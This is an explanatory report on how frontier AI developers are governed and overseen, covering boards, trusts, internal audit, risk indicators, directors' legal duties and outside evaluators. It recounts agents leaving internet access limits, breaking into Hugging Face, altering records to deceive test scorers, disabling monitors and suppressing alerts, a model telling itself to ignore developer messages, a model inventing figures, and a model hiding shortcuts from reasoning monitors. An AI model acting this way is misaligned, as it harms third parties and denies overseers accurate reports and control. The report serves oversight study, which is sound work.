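*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists six directors and one vacancy on the company's board in early October. The trust had elected three of the directors: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors had elected. While the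 fourth seat was empty, these three could hold the trust's directors to a three-to-three tie.

Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion would fail anyway. The tie-break matters more for milder measures. If the three trust-elected directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had opposed the delay, Amodei would have decided the question himself. Loops described the charter as it stood before the listing and expected Anthropic to amend it again, so the tie-break may since have changed, though a board with one empty seat could still split three to three.

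The trust also has less secure control over one of its four board seats than over the others, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the trust needs anyone else's consent to fill that seat, whoever can withhold consent can keep the trust at three directors out of six. The trust therefore controls Anthropic's board only while all four seats are filled, and the trustees had left one empty for at least four months.

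Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Both owe their seats to the trust, which is reassuring, but their position differs from that of OpenAI's SSC because they belong to the company's own board and must balance safety against returns. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The board could presumably stop a release, as any board could, but nobody has promised a state attorney general that a particular committee will keep that power.

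### How the trust's powers can change

Critics have worried for years about the terms for amending the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. If Amazon and Google could gather enough votes to abolish the trust, the trustees would have to consider those companies' reaction before every serious decision.

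Loops later found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter did allow Class T stock to be converted into common stock, which would end the trust's special rights, but only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes of stock. Any way to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

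The structure Anthropic adopted for its listing appears to reduce the danger from outside investors. The large commercial partners mostly hold Class N stock, which has no general voting rights (and is unrelated to OpenAI's Class N). But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain limited matters, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

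This coalition of founders and staff resembles the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when employees had no formal vote and won by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, founders and staff together would have a legal means of overruling the trust. That could be a sensible protection against trustees who go wrong, since employees may understand the technology better than anyone on the board. It could also fail when it matters most, because employees who own valuable stock and admire their founders aren't a very independent check on them. The charity weighting helps a little by giving more say to people who will keep less of the money.

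### Companies under a founder or a parent

The other large American developers have no comparable trust or nonprofit. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose managers can overrule or replace the laboratory's leaders much as they could those of any other division. In one sense DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is easier to dismiss than Altman or Amodei, because no supermajority is needed to remove him. But the managers who could dismiss him also run the business that sells his models. They answer to Alphabet's board, whose election the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long controlled through stock with ten votes per share.

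At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg holds super-voting stock in Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, concentrated power in Musk when it listed its shares earlier in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Directors of such a company may have the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but he can use his votes to replace them.

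| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The Foundation chooses all of them | Reportedly, two-thirds of the non-employee directors |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four, the founders in effect choose three | A majority of the board |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, as the parent company | Alphabet's management and board |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding the decisive votes | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace |
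| SpaceX's AI division | Shareholders of SpaceX, where Musk holds control | The board of SpaceX, in practice only with Musk's assent |

Anthropic's founders have more power than the comparison with OpenAI suggests, but less than Zuckerberg or Musk. No founder can use the Class F share alone, and the seven together can't elect a majority of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, although the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity.

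### Are these bodies powerless?

The critics' best argument is that a trust or nonprofit board may have every legal power it needs and never use those powers against managers, because its members are busy, poorly informed, friendly with the founders or afraid of wrecking the company. Frazier called relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Thezvi thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Not For Private Gain complained in September that the OpenAI Foundation still had no chief executive of its own, and that outsiders did not know whether the SSC had learned of the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion.

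Anthropic replies that it limited the trust deliberately. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that during the OpenAI crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic had consulted about the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim of the design but that she could imagine a similar crisis at the company. Israel is right that the trustees can't dismiss Amodei overnight, but they can still start a fight over the board that ends with his dismissal. The critics would have a point if the trustees couldn't do even that.

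OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does not seem powerless. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that managers hadn't pushed back when the committee used its authority. That is encouraging, though it may mean only that the committee has never asked managers to give up much. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a thinner record. It has elected directors, and the company must notify it before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, but there is no public case of it forcing managers to change course. If managers consult the trust early, it might never need to, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence either way.

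Investors have a reasonable case for limiting these bodies. In 2023, directors with no money at stake put a company worth more than $80 billion at risk within days, on evidence they hadn't checked. Shareholders who can't vote such people out may reasonably want slower procedures, high thresholds for dismissal and some way to replace a trust that behaves badly. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict even with their long-term financial interests. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* adds that the structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors. Investors bought the stock anyway, perhaps because the limits on the trust reassured them or because they expected Anthropic to grow regardless.

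But investors sometimes want companies to take less risk. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. The activists could bring the issue to a vote but didn't have enough votes to win. Anthropic's public shareholders would have the same difficulty if they thought the founders and the trustees were both being careless.

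## How safety problems inside a company reach its board

Directors, trustees and shareholders can act only on problems they know about, and at a frontier developer the first person to notice a problem is usually an engineer reading a log. The engineer may mistake the odd behaviour for a software fault, and a team leader with a release due in two weeks may be glad to agree. A safety manager has to rank the problem against thirty other reports, and an executive has to choose what goes into the papers for the next board meeting. Even if nobody hides anything, when each of these four people independently passes on 80 percent of the problems the directors ought to hear about, only about 41 percent reach the board (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

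A company can make safety problems more likely to reach its board by giving the board a source of information outside the chain of managers, which is the purpose of an internal audit team. It can also decide in advance which problems must go to the board, whatever the managers think of them.

### Three lines of responsibility

Most listed companies, especially banks, divide risk management according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The first line is the operating teams, which at an AI developer are the researchers and engineers who train, test and run the models. They are responsible for the risks they create. The second line is a risk function, whose specialists in safety, security and compliance help and challenge the operating teams. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. It doesn't build or approve anything itself,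 and it reports to the board instead of to senior management.

Suppose an AI agent reaches the internet during a test that was meant to be offline. The research team should stop the test and report it. The risk function should find out whether other tests have the same weakness and insist on a fix. Months later, an internal auditor would ask how quickly the research team reported the event, whether anyone checked the fix, and whether the board papers described the event accurately.

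In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) warns that people in AI often use "internal audit" for any check a company makes of its own models. He uses it for a team that reports directly to the board. A developer can employ hundreds of people to test models and still have nobody who tells the directors whether the testing is any good. Schuett argues that internal auditors would find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and give staff somewhere to raise concerns. At OpenAI in 2023, such a team could have checked Sam Altman's account of the GPT-4 approvals as part of its routine work.

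### How an audit works

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out five stages of internal audit. The auditors first study how the organisation works, then identify and rank its risks. Next they list every team, system and process they could examine (the "audit universe"). From this list they choose what to examine over the coming months, in a plan that the head of audit proposes and the board approves. Finally they carry out the audits and report.

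An audit might check whether the company's monitoring software covers the agents in its internal tests. The auditors would get the list of test runs from the computing cluster, because the safety team might not know about every run. They might draw 60 runs at random and check whether a monitor was working on each one, whether it raised an alert and what the person on call did next. If they found nine runs without a monitor, all of them tests of hacking ability, they would write this up as a finding, with a severity rating, a cause, the name of the manager responsible and a deadline for fixing the problem. The manager could dispute the finding in the report but couldn't delete it. After the deadline, the auditors would check whether anyone had fixed the problem.

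If all 60 sampled runs had a working monitor, the auditors could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of all runs lacked one. At a company with a million runs a month, that could still mean 50,000 unmonitored runs, so the auditors would do better to sample the most dangerous tests separately.

Gomez and colleagues sort audits into three levels. Model-level audits test whether a model behaves as its safety tests indicate. They give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce experts, slow down releases and go out of date quickly. System-level audits cover the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, and ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work. Governance-level audits cover who may approve a release, who may override a safeguard and how warnings are passed up the company. They cost the least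 and stay valid the longest.

An auditor can find some safety problems, such as a monitor that nobody switched on, without knowing how the model reasons. Other audits do need a deeper understanding of the model, so the common objection that auditors can't understand frontier models well enough to be useful applies only to those audits.

Timing is a harder problem, because a yearly audit could miss several major models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that one comes out roughly every 110 days. They recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies, with continuous automated checks as one option. Access is another difficulty, because auditors need to see logs, code and unreleased models, and each person given access might leak them. Gomez and colleagues suggest measures including tiers of access, supervised "clean rooms" and permissions that expire. They also see advantages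 in a hybrid team, in which an in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists as needed.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, requires companies to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that their handling of severe risks is adequate. Companies can meet this requirement without an internal audit team. A paper published in December 2025 found little evidence that anyone was checking how developers' organisations worked as a whole, rather than checking particular models and security controls.

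### Where internal audit falls short

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individuals being able to recognise bad practices. The research he reviews associates internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. Well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors, so these associations don't establish that internal audit causes the improvements. Lower perceived risk is also weak evidence of a benefit, since an audit that wrongly reassured managers would lower it too.

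Wells Fargo had a large internal audit department throughout the years when its employees were opening millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank's independent directors investigated and reported in 2017 that the auditors had generally rated the relevant controls as effective. The auditors had checked whether the bank had procedures for catching misconduct by salespeople, but hadn't asked why there was so much of it.

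A bank's auditor knows what a sound loan file looks like, but there is no settled standard for testing whether an AI model will deceive its supervisors. The comparison with banking therefore holds well for routine questions about logs, approvals and deadlines, but poorly for judgements about the models themselves.

### Indicators with trigger levels

An audit covers one subject at a time. Between audits, a board can follow risk indicators, which are numbers that tend to change before or along with harm. Each indicator needs a trigger level, the value at which the company automatically reports it to the board. The directors should choose this level before anyone has a pending release that it could delay. The levels below are illustrative.

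| Indicator | What the company counts | When it goes to the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incidents | Cases in which an agent used a system without permission or a major safeguard failed | Within 24 hours if it affected anyone outside the company; otherwise at three cases in a month |
| Overdue fixes | Repairs of high-severity problems that have passed their agreed date | When any repair is 30 days late |
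| Exceptions granted | Decisions to let a test, training run or release go ahead without a required safeguard | At once for the most capable models; otherwise at five in a quarter |
| Agent activity monitored | Share of agent runs with a working monitor, counted separately for each type of work | Below 99 percent for any type, or at once for a high-risk test with no monitor |
| Safety staff departures | Share of safety staff who left in the past 12 months | Above 15 percent, or when a team's leader resigns |

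The separate count for each type of work is the most important detail in the table. A developer might have 2 million agent runs in a month, of which 40,000 are hacking tests with the usual safeguards off. If it monitors every run except those tests, it can truthfully report that it monitors 98 percent of agent activity. The directors would probably be satisfied with that figure, even though the unmonitored 2 percent includes the company's most dangerous work.

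Departure rates need a different sort of care because safety teams are small. If seven people leave a department of 40, the rate is 17.5 percent and the board should hear about it. In a team of six, one person moving abroad for family reasons brings the rate to about 17 percent, which is also above the trigger. The rate doesn't show whether someone left for family reasons or in protest, so when it crosses the trigger, a director should speak to whoever left.

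Trigger levels can also be too sensitive. Directors who receive forty alerts a month will stop reading them, and managers will come to treat board review as a formality. Managers may instead reclassify incidents to stay below the trigger level, especially when their bonuses depend on the number of incidents. A board can reduce this risk by having internal auditors recalculate the figures from the original logs.

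### The Hugging Face incident as a test of detection

OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, after weeks of smaller violations inside OpenAI's own systems. The company later disclosed an unusually detailed record of the warnings, almost day by day. The table adds two details from the press to OpenAI's timeline. The alert of 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the contact of 17 July comes from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

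| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the agents' activity | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | Response leaders, who don't know about the message board |
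| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, though not who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | OpenAI still doesn't suspect its own models |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity | OpenAI's security team |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and goes public | Everyone |

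About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery. By the time OpenAI understood its role in the intrusion at Hugging Face, the intrusion was over and the FBI knew about it, according to a Reuters report cited in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*.

METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate part of the episode, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also found that agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions, mostly to deceive the software that scored their test. OpenAI's monitors would have caught all this, but they were not running on these tests. They did cover many of the company's training runs and most of the work of its internal coding agents, so a company-wide average of monitoring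 coverage would have looked respectable.

The team in May, the on-call staff in June and the response leaders in July each knew only some of the facts. If a rule had sent every case of unauthorised internet access to one named person, that person could have put these facts together before the break-in. OpenAI concluded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

The on-call staff deserve some sympathy, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many similar alerts they handled that month or how many were harmless, so outsiders can't tell how unreasonable their decision looked at the time. The executives' conduct is harder to excuse. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It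 Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI told the Times that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

The same employees said that Altman was not closely involved in security and that company president Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer made many of the daily decisions. If that is right, a director who asked the chief executive directly about security might have received an honest but uninformative answer.

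The timeline in OpenAI's August account doesn't show when its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) first heard of the problem. If the triggers in the table of indicators had been in place, directors would have heard about the unmonitored hacking tests before the tests began, and could have asked what else would contain the models.

The directors could not have managed the crisis itself. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours, and no board meets that quickly. But directors can decide beforehand who may stop a test, on what evidence, and who must approve restarting it.

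OpenAI has since changed its rules along these lines. For the most severe alerts, responders now have to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the test went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The company also requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI didn't specify in its summary of these changes when an alert has to reach the SSC or the board.

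DT Next reports that a newer model later got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review of past activity found more cases that nobody had noticed. OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models.

### More than 80 losses of control

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, his complaint says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during tests. These aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. OpenAI replied in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

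A high count can mean that a company is searching honestly. A company that never looks for escaped agents will report none, so a regulator who punished high counts would discourage companies from looking. For the board, how many of the 80 it knew about at the time matters more than the total, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly.

Companies discover many of these cases late. OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models in September 2026. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working notes on 18 July, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI discovered this on 9 August, according to *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. In another, on 15 May, a model used access keys it found exposed online and then invented the figures it couldn't obtain. OpenAI noticed ten days later.

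Under the reporting framework that OpenAI introduced with those six cases, any employee can flag misbehaviour and ask the company to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further. This is better than disclosure at the company's convenience, but it leaves the important decision with managers, and directors who read the published reports will learn only what managers chose to pursue. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about another incident, involving a German wiki, for weeks before the company confirmed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that the incident didn't fit neatly into the EU code's categories for mandatory reports,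 which cover security breaches and serious harm.

Nearly all of this happened before release or inside the company, where oversight is weakest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its main document for complying with Californian and European law, applies to released models but only "in some cases" to models used internally. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks mostly miss developers' internal use of a model before its release.

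An agent inside a developer can be more dangerous than the same agent used by a customer, because it may run with fewer safeguards and it works near the company's code, credentials and next generation of models. A board should treat such agents somewhat as a bank treats employees who can move money. It needs a current list of which models are in use inside the company, what each can access, who monitors it and who can shut it off. The list is tedious to compile and changes every week, so it suits automated checks that auditors can run continuously.

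### When an indicator goes quiet

The number of alerts can fall because the models are behaving better or because the company has become worse at seeing what they do. Google published an unusually clear example in October 2026.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that during one training run, Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The penalty had taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts, which was easier than giving them up. Google gave this as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

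A board that tracked only the open mentions would have seen a 61 percent improvement and might have relaxed its supervision. Any indicator becomes less reliable once it serves as a target, for people as much as for models. Here the damage came from a mistake, so directors can't rule out this kind of damage by trusting the good faith of the staff.

The same doubt applies to more encouraging figures. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found instructions to conceal mistakes or misconduct in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 percent while training the later GPT-6 Astra. This eightfold drop may well reflect better training, but the rate includes only what the monitor detected, and a more capable model may hide things in ways the monitor misses.

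Monitors can also fail because agents interfere with them. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a dashboard shows only the number of alerts, its readers can't tell a disabled monitor from a well-behaved agent.

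One remedy is to test the monitor with staged violations. Suppose that in March a company feeds its monitor 200 of them and the monitor catches 180, or 90 percent. At that rate, the 50 genuine alerts it raises that month suggest about 56 real violations. In April the monitor raises only 20 genuine alerts, but it catches just 60 of the 200 staged cases, or 30 percent. The estimate for April is then about 67 real violations, roughly a fifth more than in March, even though alerts fell by 60 percent.

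The method works only as well as the staged cases resemble real ones, and nobody can stage a kind of violation they haven't thought of. So a board should also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on a model's own account of itself, such as network records and spot checks of finished work. If this evidence conflicts with the monitor's findings, the directors learn that at least one source is wrong, even if nobody yet knows which.

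In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The regulator's performance indicators had shown no serious trouble because none of them measured corrosion of the lid. Safety problems in AI are harder to detect because an AI system, unlike corrosion, can learn which measurements to avoid.

### The directors' legal duty to have a reporting system

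OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware law gives their directors some reason to build these reporting systems. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to their attention, and then monitor it. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose employees had broken the law on payments to doctors. If directors breach it, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf.

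For two decades such suits almost always failed. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings of listeria in the company's plants. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings to it. The company argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court held that this wasn't enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors themselves needed a way to monitor it.

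Two years later a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and relied on managers to raise the subject when they saw fit. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

A company that sells frontier AI models would find it hard to argue that the models' safety isn't critical to its business. But the duty is easier to satisfy than these cases suggest. Shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to create a reporting system or by knowingly ignoring the warnings it produced. OpenAI has the SSC and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, so the first kind of claim would probably fail against both. To show that directors ignored warnings, shareholders must prove that the warnings reached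 them, and in the Hugging Face case the early ones appear to have stopped well below the board. As long as some reporting system exists, directors are easier to defend when warnings don't reach them, even though this is bad for safety.

The closest precedent is also discouraging for shareholders. In 2020 attackers used software from SolarWinds to get into the systems of the company's customers. Shareholders sued, alleging that the committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board for more than two years. A Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2022. It found the oversight poor but not in bad faith, and stressed that the directors hadn't allowed the company to break the law. An AI developer may be more exposed on that point, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Directors who knowingly let managers ignore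 the framework would be tolerating a violation of law, which Delaware judges treat much more severely than a bad business risk.

Many of the remaining claims fail on procedural grounds. Before they can question witnesses, shareholders usually have to show that the current directors are too compromised to decide whether the company should sue. They build their case from internal documents that they have a right to request from the company, but in 2025 Delaware limited this right mainly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders therefore usually can't use it to get an engineer's alarmed message to a colleague. Any money they recover goes to the company, so Hugging Face would get nothing from a successful shareholder suit against OpenAI's directors.

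A 2023 ruling may matter more for how warnings get from engineers to the board. In a case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility, and that this duty includes reporting serious warning signs upward. An executive who deliberately withheld a warning about unmonitored tests could in principle be liable. The standard is still bad faith, so an executive who sincerely thought the warning was exaggerated would not be.

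## What independent evaluators and regulators can see

A company that checks itself decides which questions to ask, which logs to search and what to tell its board. Even an honest company can miss things this way. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that month that one of its classifiers (automated filters that catch dangerous requests) had a gap that the company had not noticed for eleven months. Anthropic then changed one of its chemical and biological risk ratings for the worse. The earlier rating had relied on a safeguard that was weaker than the company believed.

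Outside evaluators can ask questions that managers have no reason to ask, and an oversight body can compare the evaluators' answers with the company's. How much the evaluators add depends mainly on what the company lets them see.

### Levels of access

| What the outsider examines | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public documents | The company's promises, and weaknesses in its argument that a model is safe | Whatever the company left out or hasn't noticed |
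| The released model | Dangerous abilities and safeguards that users can get around | Models used only inside the company, and versions without safeguards |
| Unreleased models | The same problems, while there is still time to delay the release | How the company uses and monitors its models |
| Internal records | Past incidents, gaps in monitoring, and differences between the evidence and the company's summary of it | Anything nobody recorded |
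| Interviews with staff | Doubts, disagreements and places to look | Whether the person is right |

Public documents at least let an outsider test a company's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this with Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the claim but thought that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. METR had seen non-public material, and a reader with only the published version would have had little basis for accepting the claim.

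Public evidence is weakest for models that companies use only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders can't confidently infer from this evidence what such models do or how risky they are. The paper recommends that companies describe a model's abilities and safeguards to selected staff and government agencies before using the model internally.

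Anyone with an account can test a released model, but by then the public already has it. The released version may also behave much better than the one in the laboratory. ChatGPT had extra safeguards, so someone testing it in June 2026 would probably have seen very little of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

Testing before release gives an oversight body time to order a hold, but it usually covers one model. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. The next day, an internal OpenAI security tool raised the alert about agents in the hacking tests, and on-call staff let it pass. METR can hardly be blamed for this, because it had evaluated a product and most of the problems came from a research prototype.

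Evaluators who can see internal records can assess the whole company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger that agents inside a developer might start operating without its knowledge or permission. METR (2026) later told its supporters that, for this kind of risk, repeating company-wide assessments looked much more promising than the usual check on one model at its public release. The events at OpenAI support that view but also show how quickly an assessment goes out of date. METR's study covered the four weeks to 16 March, and OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages on 12 May.

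Records can also change an evaluator's view of a report's details without changing their view of its conclusion. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found some of the supporting claims weak.

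Interviews can uncover things that nobody wrote down, such as a team's habit of switching off a monitor whenever it slows a test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on staff interviews as well as internal documents and written answers. An interview is much less useful if a manager is in the room, and in October 2026 METR proposed that developers let evaluators talk to staff privately, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

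### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report

In its 186-page August report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on several claims. Anthropic said that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use in secret, and that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It also said that monitoring and security would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. The argument can survive the failure of one claim if the others are sound.

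Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material the company had withheld from the public, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but didn't alter their conclusions.

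Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's agreement with the rating is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because it was based mostly on what the models couldn't yet do, and Anthropic is working hard to build models that can do more. A director who read only that METR agreed might approve the next model on the same grounds, even though the main one may no longer hold. The director would do better to ask managers what evidence would support the rating if the models were as capable as the company hopes to make them.

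Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of how a monitor fails could help somebody evade it. But the public learned that the reviewers had seen worse evidence only because Anthropic didn't use its right to cut their remark about it.

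METR had far more access for the two documents it published on 5 November. Anthropic gave it internal data over about eleven weeks and let it interview employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but this time METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A board needs an outside opinion on that question because managers who report a crossed threshold may create more work and delay for themselves.

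The accompanying study found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for much of the speed-up. METR's team members disagreed about some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't easily judge who was right. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

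Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Testing by governments

In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test, which examined an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90 percent of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks and 36 percent of the apprentice-level ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The institutes are now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

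Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit can't get. They don't need a developer's money, but they have needed its permission. The American institute began this work under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. More recently, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Such agreements are useful, but a board shouldn't assume that the government has examined a particular model, or anything the company keeps for internal use.

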